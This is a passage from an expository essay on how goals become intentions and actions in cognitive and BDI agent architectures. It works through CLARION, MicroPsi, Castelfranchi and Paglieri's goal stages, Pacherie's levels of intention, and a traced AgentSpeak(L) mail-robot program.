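With the factor of 0.30, the formula would never create a charging goal at the far end of the building, because even a completely flat battery would give the goal a strength of only about 0.33. With the factor of 0.60, the goal appears there when the charge falls to about 19%. That may still be too late, because a robot that has further to go should set off sooner, but the formula treats a distant charger as a poor opportunity. The food formula comes from a model of human motivation, and the engineer would have to change how it handles distance before she could rely on it to keep the robot charged.

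The goal is stored as an entry in a list, with a type ("recharge") and optional details, such as which charger to use. Each entry has an activation that decays after the agent sets the goal and rises if it sets the goal again. Each time the agent sets the goal, it adds *c* × *t*^(−*d*) to the activation, where *t* is the time since then and *c* and *d* are constants. If *c* is 1 and *d* is 0.5, a goal set once has an activation of 0.5 after four minutes and 0.25 after sixteen. The goal outlasts the signal that caused it, but unlike Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals, it fades even if the agent has neither achieved it nor found it impossible.

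*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) suggests that goal selection in CLARION follows Clark Hull's theory from the 1940s, in which animals act to reduce their drives. On this reading, the agent selects a new goal when the drive behind the old one falls below a threshold. This describes someone who stops eating when she is full, but it doesn't fit the calculation above, where the agent chooses recharging while the delivery drive is still at 0.40. Wilson and colleagues also state that acting on a drive need not reduce it.

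The relevance numbers are compatible with incentive learning. *The Motivational and Meta-Cognitive Subsystems*, an undated set of slides by Wilson, Helie and Sun, describes relevance as how well a goal has addressed a drive in the past. A rat with a strong hunger drive could therefore still give little strength to the goal of getting a certain food if it had never eaten that food while hungry.

### Learned goals in PSI and MicroPsi

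This kind of learning is central to the PSI theory of the German psychologist Dietrich Dörner, which Joschka Bach developed into an architecture called MicroPsi. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence* describes how MicroPsi gets from a need to a plan, and presents it as the most detailed account of where an agent's goals come from.

According to *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025), the agent starts with a small set of physiological, social and cognitive needs, each with a set point. A deviation from the set point produces an urge. The agent learns its goals from the situations and actions that have satisfied or frustrated its urges. A motive consists of an urge, a goal learned in this way and a plan for reaching that goal.

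A mail robot of this kind would leave the factory without a charging goal. When its charge first fell below the set point, it would have an urge but no particular action to take. If it happened to roll onto a charging plate, the urge would weaken and the robot would store being on the plate as a goal. The next time its charge was low, the urge would call up that goal, and the robot could plan a route to the plate. It might also learn to avoid a steep ramp that had drained its battery.

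Urges also have general effects on the agent. Depending on their strength and urgency, they change its arousal, how finely it processes its representations, and how it divides attention between its surroundings and its own thoughts. They also set a threshold that a new urge must pass to interrupt the current activity, which serves much the same function as the nursemaid's filter.

If the robot had to find the charging plate by chance, its battery could easily run out the first time it got low. A designer could build in only the goal of reaching the plate and let the robot learn the rest, such as which of several chargers is usually free.

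### Do goals have to serve a reward?

Many theories explain behaviour as the pursuit of external rewards such as food and money. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) points to behaviour that doesn't seem to fit, such as newborns' spontaneous movements and small children's curiosity. One response is to add intrinsic rewards. On this view, a child explores because gaining information is itself rewarding.

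In a 2009 article, Sloman argued that an agent can acquire a goal without any reward. Evolution could have produced mechanisms that create a goal whenever certain conditions occur, much as a reflex produces a movement, which he called architecture-based motivation. For example, a kitten might have a mechanism that gives it the goal of catching anything small that moves. Kittens with this mechanism become better hunters, which would explain why it spread, but the kitten doesn't have to expect or receive any reward for the chase.

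*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, also starts from evolution but has it shape the agent's rewards. In this framework, a good reward function is one that leads to evolutionary success across a range of environments. The kitten chases things because its ancestors left more offspring when they found chasing rewarding.

On both accounts, the kitten isn't trying to become a better hunter. The accounts differ on whether the moving object triggers the chase directly or through a reward signal inside the kitten. In a machine, we can check for such a signal. The nursemaid's design has none, yet the nursemaid still forms a goal when a baby is near a ditch, so goals without reward are at least possible.

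It is harder to tell in an animal, because a theorist can assign a reward to whatever the animal does. Murayama and Jach (2025), in *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, warn that theorists can make a model fit by adding a "bonus" to the value of a behaviour, which leaves the behaviour's origin unexplained. The reward account of the kitten therefore needs separate evidence of a reward, such as kittens learning to do other things for a chance to chase.

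An architecture can also contain both drives and reward. CLARION calculates reward from the agent's drives, its goals and what it senses because, as Wilson and colleagues note, the world doesn't supply an agent with a number for how well it is doing. In a mail robot built this way, reward would help the robot learn the quickest route to the charger, but reaching the charger would be rewarding only because the robot already had a drive for power or a goal of recharging.

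### Needs as black boxes

Psychologists often explain complex human behaviour by needs, such as the need to belong or the need for competence. Kou Murayama and Hayley Jach argue that these terms often refer to a black box. Their main example is the need for competence, which psychologists define as a motivation to experience mastery and success. It is supposed to explain why monkeys solve puzzles and why people study a subject for years without any obvious reward. But saying that people explore because they need to master their environment doesn't explain what this need is or how it makes them explore.

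The gap causes trouble in research too. Suppose a psychologist wants to know whether satisfying the need for competence improves maths exam results. She could control for self-esteem, but self-esteem may be part of having that need satisfied, in which case controlling for it makes no sense. Since nobody has specified what satisfying the need consists of, she has no good way to decide whether to control for it.

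Murayama and Jach propose describing the processes that produce the behaviour. In their example, an agent notices a gap in its knowledge, estimates how rewarding it would be to fill the gap, and looks for the information if the estimate is high enough. Finding the information is rewarding, so the agent comes to value similar information more. Its new knowledge also reveals further gaps, so it keeps searching. Such an agent would seem to have a need for competence, although none of its components represents one. Murayama and Jach conclude that the need is a pattern people see in the behaviour rather than a cause of it.

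One objection is that the model still assumes a motivation to seek rewarding information. Murayama and Jach agree, and say that motivation-like assumptions can't be eliminated without understanding basic biological or physical mechanisms. But they argue that this assumption is narrower and leads to further questions, such as whether information is rewarding because it is novel or because it reduces uncertainty. They also accept that talk of needs is useful for prediction, and that explanations at different levels serve different purposes.

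A defender of the need for competence could say that the loop of gaps and rewards *is* the need, just as a thermostat's dial and switch are what keep the room warm, and that the need would then cause the behaviour. This seems partly a dispute about words, but Murayama and Jach have the stronger case on one point. Their model explains why exploration and long-term study go together, since the reward of new information produces exploration and the feedback loop sustains study. Calling the loop a "need" doesn't explain this. However, their example shows only that an agent can do without a component for competence. A program that tracked its own success rate and chose tasks to raise it would have one.

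Murayama and Jach largely exempt hunger and thirst from their criticism when these states only change how much an agent values food or water. Balleine found that hunger didn't raise the value rats placed on an unfamiliar food until they had eaten it while hungry, which suggests that even this change can involve several steps.

The criticism also applies to some of CLARION's drives. Wilson and colleagues give the drive for recognition and achievement a strength of 0.40 × deficit × stimulus + 0.10. The battery drive has a similar formula, but a voltmeter can measure its deficit. No such instrument exists for achievement, so an engineer who wanted to give the mail robot the recognition and achievement drive would have to decide what reduces the deficit. If the engineer chose the number of parcels delivered, the robot might favour short trips to nearby rooms. If the engineer chose thanks from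 the staff, the robot might learn to stay near the people who thank it most.

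## How does a goal become an intention and then an action?

The mail robot may have the goal of recharging and still never drive to the charger, because it expects to be given a fresh battery, has something more urgent to do, or finds its way blocked. *The role of beliefs in goal dynamics* (Castelfranchi and Paglieri, 2007) describes the steps by which a desire becomes an intention, and explains each step by what the agent believes.

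### Four stages

The two researchers had set out the model a year earlier in the slides for a talk. In the slides, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2006), in *The Role of Beliefs in Goal Dynamics*, define a goal as a representation of a state of the world that has the function of steering behaviour towards that state. A goal can have this function without steering anything yet. Whether it gets that far depends on the agent's beliefs, some of which must be present and others absent:

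| The goal becomes | Beliefs that help it through | Beliefs that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Something has happened that triggers the goal, or a condition attached to the goal holds | |
| Pursuable | | The goal is already achieved, will come about by itself, or is impossible |
| Chosen | The goal is valuable, or time is running out | It costs too much, or it conflicts with another goal |
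| Executive | A particular action would achieve it | The agent lacks the skill, or the circumstances are wrong |

Suppose it is 4:30, and the robot has a parcel for room 214, where the office closes at 5:00. The delivery takes fifteen minutes, so the robot must leave by 4:45. Its battery is at 40%, and it must leave for the charger by 5:15 or it won't get there. Recharging takes an hour.

The two goals become active in different ways. The low reading triggers the recharging goal through a link that the engineer built in. The delivery goal is conditional: if there is a parcel in the tray, the parcel should reach its addressee. This goal becomes active when the robot comes to believe that there is a parcel in the tray.

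The robot then evaluates the two goals. It doesn't believe that either is already achieved, will come about without its help, or is impossible, so both are pursuable.

Next the robot has to deliberate, because it can't be at the charger and in room 214 at the same time. Paglieri and Castelfranchi call this an instrumental incompatibility, since the goals compete for the same resources. Goals can also contradict each other, such as keeping the parcel in room 214 all night and keeping it in the safe all night. Or two goals can make each other unnecessary, as when there are two chargers and the robot has no reason to visit both.

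When two goals conflict, the agent keeps each one unless it prefers the other. Its preference depends on its beliefs about each goal's value and urgency, where urgency means when, if ever, it will be too late to achieve the goal. If the robot values both goals equally, it chooses the delivery, because the chance to make the delivery ends first.

Finally, the robot checks whether it can act. It believes that taking the lift to the second floor will get the parcel to room 214, that the lift is working, and that it can operate the buttons. The delivery goal is now executive, so the robot sets off and will recharge afterwards.

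Changing a single belief can change what the robot does:

| What the robot believes instead | Stage affected | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| The tray is empty | Activation of the delivery goal | Goes straight to the charger |
| A technician will swap its battery at five | Evaluation of the recharging goal | Delivers the parcel and doesn't go to the charger |
| The office is open until seven | Deliberation | Recharges first, then delivers |
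| The lift, its only way up, is out of order | Checking | Still intends to deliver, but can't set off |

In the last case, the goal may later return to the previous stage. If the lift is still broken at 4:45, the robot should conclude that it can't deliver the parcel today, and no other goal then competes with recharging. An engineer would have to decide how often the robot repeats these checks and whether it may start recharging while it waits.

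In the table of stages, a goal is pursuable as long as the agent does not believe it is impossible, so a robot that knows nothing about the lift can still adopt the delivery. Rao and Georgeff's weak realism is similarly permissive. Castelfranchi (2022), in *Purposiveness of Human Behavior*, is stricter. He says that someone who intends something believes that she knows how to achieve it, or will be able to find out, and that she will at least be in a position to try. This would prevent some wasted trips, but a robot in an unfamiliar building could intend very little if it had to be confident of more than being able to try.

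Paglieri and Castelfranchi question the order of their own stages. The robot can't judge how much effort a delivery will take until it has some idea of the route, so part of the planning has to come before the choice. They suggest that the stages may present as a sequence what several processes do in parallel. They also ask whether every stage needs beliefs. An emotion might activate a goal directly, and an agent might prefer one goal to another without believing that it is more valuable. The second possibility is easy to build, as in the CLARION example, where the robot's drive to deliver mail was a fixed number.

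### An action and the outcome that motivates it

Paglieri and Castelfranchi agree with Bratman that intentions are real and distinctive, but they think an intention is composed of goals and beliefs, much as a molecule is composed of atoms. In this they side with Cohen and Levesque, although they put the parts together differently. Using "C-GOAL" for a chosen goal and "E-GOAL" for an executive one, they define an intention for the future (FDI) and an intention for the present (PDI) as follows:

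FDI(p) = C-GOAL(p) ∧ C-GOAL(A) ∧ Bel(A is a means to p)

PDI(p) = C-GOAL(p) ∧ E-GOAL(A) ∧ Bel(A is a means to p)

Here p is an outcome and A is an action. The student who intends to be at the Tanner library at noon has chosen that outcome, has chosen to take a bus, and believes that the bus will get her there. At 11:40, when the bus is at the stop and she has the fare in her hand, taking the bus becomes an executive goal. Herzig and Lorini, summarising the model for their course, call the chosen desire an intention. The slides give a stricter definition, in which a chosen outcome without an action is only half an intention. The action may be vague at first, as when someone decides in autumn to visit Paris in spring but hasn't thought about how to get there.

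Because these definitions require a belief about means, a man who always has breakfast just before sunrise doesn't count as intending the sunrise, since he doesn't believe that his breakfast causes it. The definitions also require an action, which explains some odd ways of speaking. According to Castelfranchi, a person who says she intends that John go to Naples means that she intends to get him to go, perhaps by asking him. This fits Malle and Knobe's finding that people intend almost only their own actions.

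Castelfranchi (2014), in *Intentions in the Light of Goals*, also concludes from the two layers that an intention can fail in two ways. If the robot's wheel jams in the corridor, it has failed to perform the action. If it reaches room 214 and unloads the parcel, but the addressee has moved to another building, it has performed the action and still failed to get the parcel to her. The jammed wheel calls for a repair or another route, whereas after the misdelivery the robot needs to revise its belief that going to room 214 is a means of reaching this person, or it will make the same mistake again. A program that records only "delivery failed" lacks the information to choose between these corrections.

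Castelfranchi also denies that every intention starts as a desire, which the slides equated with an active goal. A goal can come from a duty or an instruction, and someone can adopt it without finding it attractive. The robot's delivery goal, for example, comes from whoever put the parcel in the tray.

Whether this account can replace Bratman's depends largely on whether it explains why intentions persist. The slides claim that it does, but they also list commitment and the inertia of intentions among the problems still to solve. The difficulty seems to come from the definitions, which count a goal with a rival as chosen only while the agent doesn't prefer that rival. They therefore have the same trouble as Sinhababu's account with the woman who picks one of two equally good bookshops. In 2022, Castelfranchi says that choosing a goal involves a commitment that gives it priority over new competitors.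 This describes the stability correctly, but an engineer would have to add a mechanism to produce it, such as the bonus that keeps a CLARION agent from switching between goals.

### From the plan to the hand

Castelfranchi distinguishes an intention "in agenda", such as one formed in February to spend Easter on Capri, from an intention "in action", which guides what someone is doing now. Many philosophers draw a similar line. Pacherie (2008), in *The phenomenology of action*, argues that two kinds of intention aren't enough, and that an action such as catching a bus involves three:

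- A *distal* intention settles what to do and prompts planning. The student decides in the morning to take a bus to Tanner.
- A *proximal* intention ties the plan to the situation she perceives. She decides to board *this* bus, through *that* door, now.
- A *motor* intention specifies the movements. It determines how high she lifts her foot and how wide she opens her hand to grip the rail.

In Pacherie's view, the distal intention has to use concepts because the student must be able to check it against her beliefs and other plans. It also has to leave many details open, because at breakfast she can't know which door will be nearest or who will be standing in front of it.

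The proximal intention fills in some of this detail by combining the plan with what she sees and what she knows how to do. It works at the speed of conscious perception and thought, while motor control is much faster and mostly automatic.

In Pacherie's theory, all three intentions help control the action for as long as it lasts, whereas in the theories she criticises, the earlier intention has no further role once the later one takes over. The three control different things. If the bus lurches, motor control adjusts the student's grip before she has time to think. If someone blocks the door, she can use the other one without changing her plan for the day. If she hears that her sister has been taken ill, the reasons behind her distal intention should make her get off. In Pacherie's account, a person may also change how she does something, or stop, because it has a harmful side effect that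 she didn't foresee.

A failure at one level can also lead to changes at higher levels. Bridewell's *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or “Intending” to Improve Cognitive Systems* applies the model to artificial agents, using the example of picking up a pen. An agent that fails to grasp the pen can try a different movement, choose another pen, or make a new plan.

The motor level was Pacherie's main addition, and it helps with an old puzzle in the philosophy of action. Mylopoulos and Pacherie (2019), in *Intentions*, illustrate the puzzle with John, who intends to kneel and propose marriage. When he sees his beloved, emotion makes his legs give way and he sinks to his knees. His intention caused exactly the movement he intended, yet he collapsed rather than knelt. Mylopoulos and Pacherie suggest that the causal chain bypassed the motor intention that normally produces kneeling. This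 seems right for John, and they claim only that it explains many such cases.

Brozzo, in *Motor Intentions*, objects that some motor intentions aren't intentions at all, because people should be able to become conscious of an intention, connect it with their other attitudes, and keep it consistent with them. Nobody can do this with a motor intention that specifies the exact angle of the wrist. Mylopoulos and Pacherie concede that their use of the word departs from tradition, but reply that the higher levels constrain motor intentions and detect most discrepancies, so the system as a whole remains consistent even though the lowest level can't check itself. The word matters little to an engineer, who needs to know that these states represent a goal and help to bring it about, and that the planner can't reason with them.

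### The interface problem

If reasoning can't use motor representations, how does a decision to grasp a rail lead to the right movement of the hand? Butterfill and Sinigaglia (2014) call this the interface problem in *Intention and Motor Representation in Purposive Action*.

Butterfill and Sinigaglia argue that some motor representations represent outcomes, such as grasping an object. If they described only muscle contractions and joint angles, they might just be the means of carrying out an intention, which would be less puzzling. A person grasps an object with ordinary pliers by closing her hand, and with reverse pliers by opening it. In experiments with such tools, some signs of motor activity correlate with the grasping rather than with the hand movement. An intention and a motor representation can therefore each specify an outcome for the same action, and these outcomes need to match.

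Intentions and motor representations specify an outcome in different formats, however. A route can be a line on a map or a list of written instructions, and some things are easy to do with one but not the other. Butterfill and Sinigaglia look for similar differences in what people can do with motor representations and with thoughts. When people imagine an action "from the inside", as a diver might just before diving, it takes about as long as the action would, and awkward movements take more effort to imagine. They can't normally imagine picking up something far out of reach in this way, but they can easily *suppose* that they have arms ten metres long and are picking it up. An intention is more like the supposition. Someone can intend to cross seven different bridges in 48 hours without specifying which ones, and it is hard to see how a motor representation could have that content.

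In one example, you are tied to a spinning wheel that is about to plunge you into freezing water, with a lever to your right and a button to your left. You decide that the lever is the better option, so you reach for it, grasp it and pull. It can't be an accident that your motor system prepared a movement towards the lever, which you intended to pull, and not towards the button.

Seeing the lever doesn't seem enough to cause both the intention and the motor representation, because you can see the button just as well, and you chose between them by deliberating. Some process might instead translate the intention into motor terms. Butterfill and Sinigaglia didn't rule this out, but they said nobody knew anything about such a process or how to investigate it.

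They propose that some intentions point to a motor representation instead. A person who says "Follow this route!" while holding out a map doesn't have to describe the route in words, because the map specifies it. Similarly, a surgeon might imagine several ways of picking up a delicate structure with tweezers, find one that works, and think, "Do that!" Her intention is about the action, but the motor representation determines which action it is, so neither has to be translated into the other.

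This works well for the surgeon, who has already called up the right motor representation by imagining the movement. It is less clear how it helps in the wheel example. Before "that" can refer to pulling the lever, something has to select the motor representation of pulling over that of pushing, and we still need to explain this selection. You have pulled things before, so the representation needn't be active when you form the intention, but something must still retrieve the right one when you act.

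Another answer accepts a causal link between the two formats but reduces what the intention has to specify. On this view, practice leaves a person with a general pattern for each familiar action. The pattern for grasping would have blanks for the object's position, its width and the force required. Learning the action would connect the concept of grasping with this pattern, and perception would fill in the blanks. The intention would then only have to specify the pattern and the object. This also explains why someone who has never learned to turn a cartwheel can intend to do one on her birthday but can't do it without practising first. How the connection forms is still an open question, so this answer only outlines how the translation works.

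The gap between the formats may also be narrower than it looks. Brozzo describes intentions that are as detailed as some motor representations and still meet the usual requirements for intentions. Castelfranchi holds that the content of an intention can be an image rather than a sentence. Someone who intends to empty her glass could picture it empty, compare that image with what she sees, and keep drinking until they match. These proposals suit intentions that are close to action. They don't cover the intention to cross seven bridges, which must still lead to individual steps.

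In the mail robot, an engineer builds the interface between commands and movements. The command "open door" might call a routine for turning a handle, while the camera supplies the handle's height and distance. The command and movement match because the engineer made them match, but the robot then depends on the engineer's assumptions. If it comes to a door with a round knob, it may have an intention to open the door but no movement that will do it.

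### Intending and not doing

People often don't do what they intend, even when they easily could. A man who has decided to start running on Monday may own the shoes and know the route, but still stay at home. Psychologists call this the intention-behaviour gap. Surveys can show that people who intend to exercise do so more often, but they can't show how much the intention contributes, since being fit may make people more likely both to plan exercise and to do it.

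In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran combined the results of 47 experimental tests that avoided this problem. Researchers randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened an intention or to a control group, and later compared the groups' behaviour. On average, the treatments strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations but changed behaviour by only 0.36. A typical person in the treatment groups had a stronger intention than about 75% of the controls, but did better than only about 64% of them.

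So intentions do seem to affect behaviour, but behaviour changes much less than intentions do. The exact size of this gap is less certain. Webb and Sheeran included only tests in which the treatment had significantly strengthened the intention. This probably selected some tests that overestimated the change in intention by chance, which made the gap look bigger than it is. A treatment may also have taught people a useful skill, so that some of the change in behaviour didn't come from stronger intentions. And a questionnaire about intentions and a record of gym visits have different sources of error, so the measured changes in intention and behaviour aren't strictly comparable.

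One remedy is an if-then plan, which the psychologist Peter Gollwitzer calls an implementation intention. For the goal "I will run more", such a plan might be "If I get home from work on Monday, then I will put on my running shoes before I sit down", which adds when, where and how. According to Mylopoulos and Pacherie, Gollwitzer's explanation is that the plan hands control over to the situation. The person easily notices the cue, in this case getting home, and the cue then starts the action automatically.

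This resembles what Castelfranchi says about habits. A learner driver has to decide to brake at a red light, but for an experienced driver the light triggers the braking automatically. If Gollwitzer is right, a person can partly create such an automatic link with one decision, instead of the weeks of repetition a habit takes.

Gollwitzer and Sheeran (2006), in *Implementation intentions and goal achievement*, found that if-then plans improved goal achievement by an average of 0.65 standard deviations across 94 tests. In *The when and how of planning*, an update covering 642 tests, Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer (2024) found effects between 0.27 and 0.66, depending on the kind of outcome. Effects were larger when people were highly motivated, rehearsed the plan, and used a real if-then format. Even the later figures may be too high, because researchers publish successful experiments more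 readily than failures, and a meta-analysis that misses the failures will overestimate the effect. The people who developed the idea also carried out both reviews. This doesn't make it likely that if-then plans do nothing, but a designer of a health campaign would be wise to expect an effect closer to 0.3 than to 0.65.

The gap also shows that Castelfranchi and Paglieri's stages, which explain why a goal stops by pointing to a belief, leave out forgetting. The man on the sofa may believe that running is worthwhile, that he has time and that he knows how, but have forgotten that it is Monday. As Pacherie notes, a distal intention has to stay in memory until the moment to act. An if-then plan helps because coming home reminds him of the intention, so he no longer has to remember it unprompted.

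Relying on a cue to trigger an action has risks. Mylopoulos and Pacherie point out that the cue may never appear, as when the man works from home on Monday and so never gets home from work. It may also appear when acting on it would be a mistake. An experienced driver who stops automatically at a red light has to start thinking again if there is an ambulance behind her with its siren on. A mail robot with the rule "if you pass a free charger with less than half your charge, dock" would deliberate less on most days. But at half past four, with the parcel for room 214 in its tray, it would dock at the first free charger it passed and miss the office's closing time.

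## What do beliefs, desires and intentions become in a working program?

The mail robot's docking rule specifies an event (the robot passes a free charger), a condition (its battery is less than half full) and an action. Most BDI programs consist largely of rules like this. A programmer writes the rules in advance, and the program selects which ones to use, and when, as it runs.

### The Procedural Reasoning System

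Most robot planners in the 1980s worked out a complete sequence of actions before the robot moved. In *Reactive Reasoning and Planning*, Georgeff and Lansky (1987) argue against this approach with the example of someone driving to the airport, who can't decide at home which lane to take at every junction because she learns much of what she needs on the way. They tested their alternative, the Procedural Reasoning System (PRS), on Flakey, a mobile robot at the research institute SRI International. Flakey played the part of an astronaut's assistant on a space station. It had to find its way to another room, as if to fetch a wrench, and interrupt this task if it noticed a fault in one of the station's jets.

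PRS has a database of current beliefs, a set of goals, a library of procedures, and a "process stack" of procedures it has started but not finished. Georgeff and Lansky say we can view the stack as the system's intentions.

A goal in PRS describes behaviour over a stretch of time. It may be to make something true, to test whether it is true, or to keep it true throughout. The mail robot could use the last kind for its battery, since keeping some charge in reserve isn't a job it can finish.

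Each procedure has an invocation condition, which specifies when it is useful, and a body made up mostly of further goals. Flakey's procedure for going to a room contains the goals of planning a path, leaving the current room and following the path, but doesn't specify how to achieve them. When Flakey reaches the goal of leaving the room, PRS looks for a procedure for doing so and can choose one that suits the information Flakey has gathered by then. The plans Bratman describes start out incomplete in much the same way.

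A belief alone can start some procedures. If Flakey comes to believe that there is an obstacle ahead, it begins to steer round it. Georgeff and Lansky say that a goal to avoid obstacles, or to remain safe, is implicit in this arrangement. An onlooker would say that Flakey wants to avoid collisions, but that desire isn't in its set of goals.

In the tests, Flakey planned its path, got out of its room, drove along corridors and round corners, and stopped when something blocked the way completely. When an experimenter simulated a jet fault from the keyboard, Flakey stopped what it was doing and worked through a diagnosis based on NASA's procedures for the space shuttle. The paper doesn't report how often Flakey succeeded or failed, so it shows that the design can work but not how reliably.

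### Rao and Georgeff's interpreter

Rao and Georgeff wanted to connect programs like PRS with their logic, so in 1995 they described an abstract interpreter, a loop that any BDI agent could follow. The agent keeps its beliefs, desires and intentions in three data structures and has a queue of events. On each pass, it reads the queue, lists its options, deliberates, and adds the options it selects to its intentions. It then performs any action that its intentions call for at that moment. Finally, it collects new events and drops any desires and intentions that it has fulfilled or can't fulfil.

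Rao and Georgeff say that the loop captures their theory faithfully but isn't a practical system. It assumes that the agent believes everything that follows from its beliefs, and no program can compute all of that. Nor does it explain how an agent could list its options and deliberate fast enough to keep up with events. They therefore make three simplifications, which PRS and its successor dMARS also use:

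- The agent stores only simple facts about the present, without "or" or "if". The mail robot can store that the lift is broken, but not that either the lift or the ramp is blocked.
- Information about how to achieve things goes into plans, which Rao and Georgeff treat as a special kind of belief. A plan has a triggering event, a precondition and a body of actions and subgoals.
- Each intention becomes a stack of plans. Ordinary programs use a stack to keep track of unfinished procedures: when one procedure calls another, the second goes on top, and when it ends, the first continues from where it stopped.

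Their main application was OASIS, an air-traffic system that was on trial at Sydney airport with live radar data. It had an agent for each arriving aircraft and several others for jobs such as modelling the wind, up to seventy or eighty in all. An aircraft can meet its landing time in many ways, including flying low at full speed, but the programmers included only the trajectories that used the least fuel in the plans, so the aircraft agents never had to reject wasteful ones.

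The agent that scheduled landings was single-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense. It gave up a schedule early only if it no longer believed that the next aircraft could meet its assigned time.

Rao and Georgeff also report that when the developers of an air combat simulator replaced FORTRAN rules with plans, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. This is the developers' own account of one system, and any well-designed high-level language might have saved much of that time.

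### A mail robot in AgentSpeak(L)

In 1996 Rao distilled the main ideas of PRS into a small programming language called AgentSpeak(L). The best-known implementation is Jason, an interpreter that runs an extended version of the language. Leaving aside messages between agents, each cycle goes as follows:

1. Read the sensors and update the beliefs.
2. Add an event to the queue for each change that a plan could respond to.
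3. Take one event from the queue and find the *relevant* plans, whose triggers match it.
4. Keep the *applicable* ones, whose conditions hold according to the agent's beliefs, and choose one.
5. Add that plan to an intention. A plan that responds to a sensor starts a new stack, while a plan for a subgoal goes on top of the stack that the subgoal came from.
6. Choose one intention and run one step of its top plan.

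Four plans are enough for a simple mail robot:

```
@p1 +parcel(R)                  <- !deliver(R).
@p2 +!deliver(R) : battery(ok)  <- go_to(R); unload(R).
@p3 +!deliver(R) : battery(low) <- !recharge; !deliver(R).
@p4 +!recharge : charger(free)  <- go_to(charger); charge.
```

A plus sign means that a belief or goal has just arrived, and an exclamation mark indicates a goal to achieve. R stands for any room. The plan's condition goes between the colon and the arrow, and its steps go after the arrow. The third plan therefore means: "When you get the goal of delivering to a room and your battery is low, first recharge and then deliver."

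Suppose the robot's sensors have reported that the battery is low and that no other robot is using the charger. Someone then puts a parcel for room 214 in the tray, and while the robot is charging, someone else adds one for room 101. To keep the trace short, each action finishes before the next cycle begins. The program handles events in order of arrival and alternates between intentions when two are ready. The table shows the state at the end of each cycle, omitting the belief `charger(free)`, which doesn't change.

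| Cycle | What the program does | Beliefs | Event queue | Intention stacks (top plan first) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Registers the first parcel and starts p1, which posts a delivery goal | `battery(low)`, `parcel(214)` | `+!deliver(214)` | A: p1 |
| 2 | Chooses p3, which posts the goal of recharging | `battery(low)`, `parcel(214)` | `+!recharge` | A: p3, p1 |
| 3 | Chooses p4 and drives to the charger | `battery(low)`, `parcel(214)` | empty | A: p4, p3, p1 |
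| 4 | Charges the battery, which completes p4 | `battery(low)`, `parcel(214)` | empty | A: p3, p1 |
| 5 | Registers the full battery and the second parcel, and starts p1 in a new stack, which posts a delivery goal | `battery(ok)`, `parcel(214)`, `parcel(101)` | `+!deliver(101)` | A: p3, p1<br>B: p1 |
| 6 | Chooses p2 for room 101, then runs a step of A, which posts its delivery goal again | `battery(ok)`, `parcel(214)`, `parcel(101)` | `+!deliver(214)` | A: p3, p1<br>B: p2, p1 |
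| 7 | Chooses p2 for room 214, then runs a step of B and drives to room 101 | `battery(ok)`, `parcel(214)`, `parcel(101)` | empty | A: p2, p3, p1<br>B: p2, p1 |
| 8 | Runs a step of A and drives to room 214 | `battery(ok)`, `parcel(214)`, `parcel(101)` | empty | A: p2, p3, p1<br>B: p2, p1 |
| 9 | Runs a step of B and unloads the parcel for room 101 | `battery(ok)`, `parcel(214)`, `parcel(101)` | empty | A: p2, p3, p1 |

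In cycle 3, the onlooker could explain the trip to the charger as she did before, but now an engineer could point to something in the program for each part of her sentence. The belief that the charger is free is in the database, the want was an event that p4 has just taken up, and the intention to deliver is the unfinished part of p3, waiting underneath p4.

Stack B drives the robot to room 101 in cycle 7, but stack A moves it before B can unload, so in cycle 9 the robot leaves room 101's parcel in room 214. Each stack makes sense by itself, but AgentSpeak(L) doesn't enforce Bratman's requirement that intentions be consistent, so the program never checks whether the two can be carried out together. In Jason, the programmer can fix this by marking p2 as "atomic", which stops the program from running any other intention until p2 has finished.

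### Where the three categories went

A belief in this program is an entry in a database, and its effects depend on which plans mention it. The entry `battery(low)` makes p3 applicable and p2 inapplicable. It has no effect on a robot with an empty tray, because no plan has a low battery as its trigger. That robot would store the belief that its battery was low but sit idle until the battery ran out. Adding a plan triggered by `+battery(low)` would give it the goal of recharging.

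The program doesn't store desires separately. When a plan posts a goal, the goal appears as an event in the queue, and the event leaves the queue once the program has chosen a plan to achieve it. After that, the goal exists only as a step that some plan in a stack is waiting to complete. Any goal the robot isn't yet pursuing has to be implicit in its plans, as Flakey's goal of avoiding obstacles was.

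Intentions are the stacks, and they give the robot some persistence. If someone takes the parcel for room 214 out of the tray while the robot is charging, the robot loses the belief that the parcel is there but keeps the stack, so it drives to room 214 anyway. It behaves like the robot with a list of unfinished jobs rather than the one with a weight sensor, although it has no such list.

The stack can also disappear too easily. Suppose another robot is at the charger in cycle 3. Then p4 isn't applicable, and the goal of recharging fails. A programmer can write a Jason plan for such a failure, for example one that waits a minute and tries again. This program doesn't have one, so Jason drops the whole stack, including the delivery. The robot still believes that a parcel for room 214 is in its tray, but p1 responds only when that belief *arrives*, so the robot won't try again until someone takes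 the parcel out and puts it back.

Nearly everything the robot does, including these mistakes, comes from its plans, although the everyday triad of belief, desire and intention has no word for them. The four plans contain its knowledge of how to deliver mail, the link between a low battery and recharging, and the decision to recharge before a delivery. Their order can also express preferences. If several plans are applicable, Jason by default chooses the one that comes first in the file, so a programmer who rearranges the plans to make them easier to read may unintentionally change what the robot prefers.

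Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, call desires "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity". They complain that most formal models include either desires or goals but not both, and so leave out how desires become goals. Their proposal keeps desires separate from goals and adds obligations, which come from dealings with particular agents, and norms, which come from belonging to a group.

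In an example from Dignum and colleagues, a program has to buy its owner one copy of a book but owes money to three sellers: 40 dollars to Amazon, 35 to eBay and 28 to a broker called El Cheapo. The owner can spend at most 50 dollars. Her wish to pay as little as possible favours El Cheapo, where the total would be 38 dollars, including a 10-dollar fee for cancelling the Amazon order. The penalties for breaking each obligation favour paying Amazon, and a norm that public commitments come first favours eBay. Dignum and colleagues suggest that an agent should rank such considerations and derive consistent goals from the ranking, though they claim to solve only simple cases. An AgentSpeak(L) program could make the same purchase, but its programmer would have to write the ranking into the conditions of its plans or into the code that chooses between them.

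### The gap between the logic and the program

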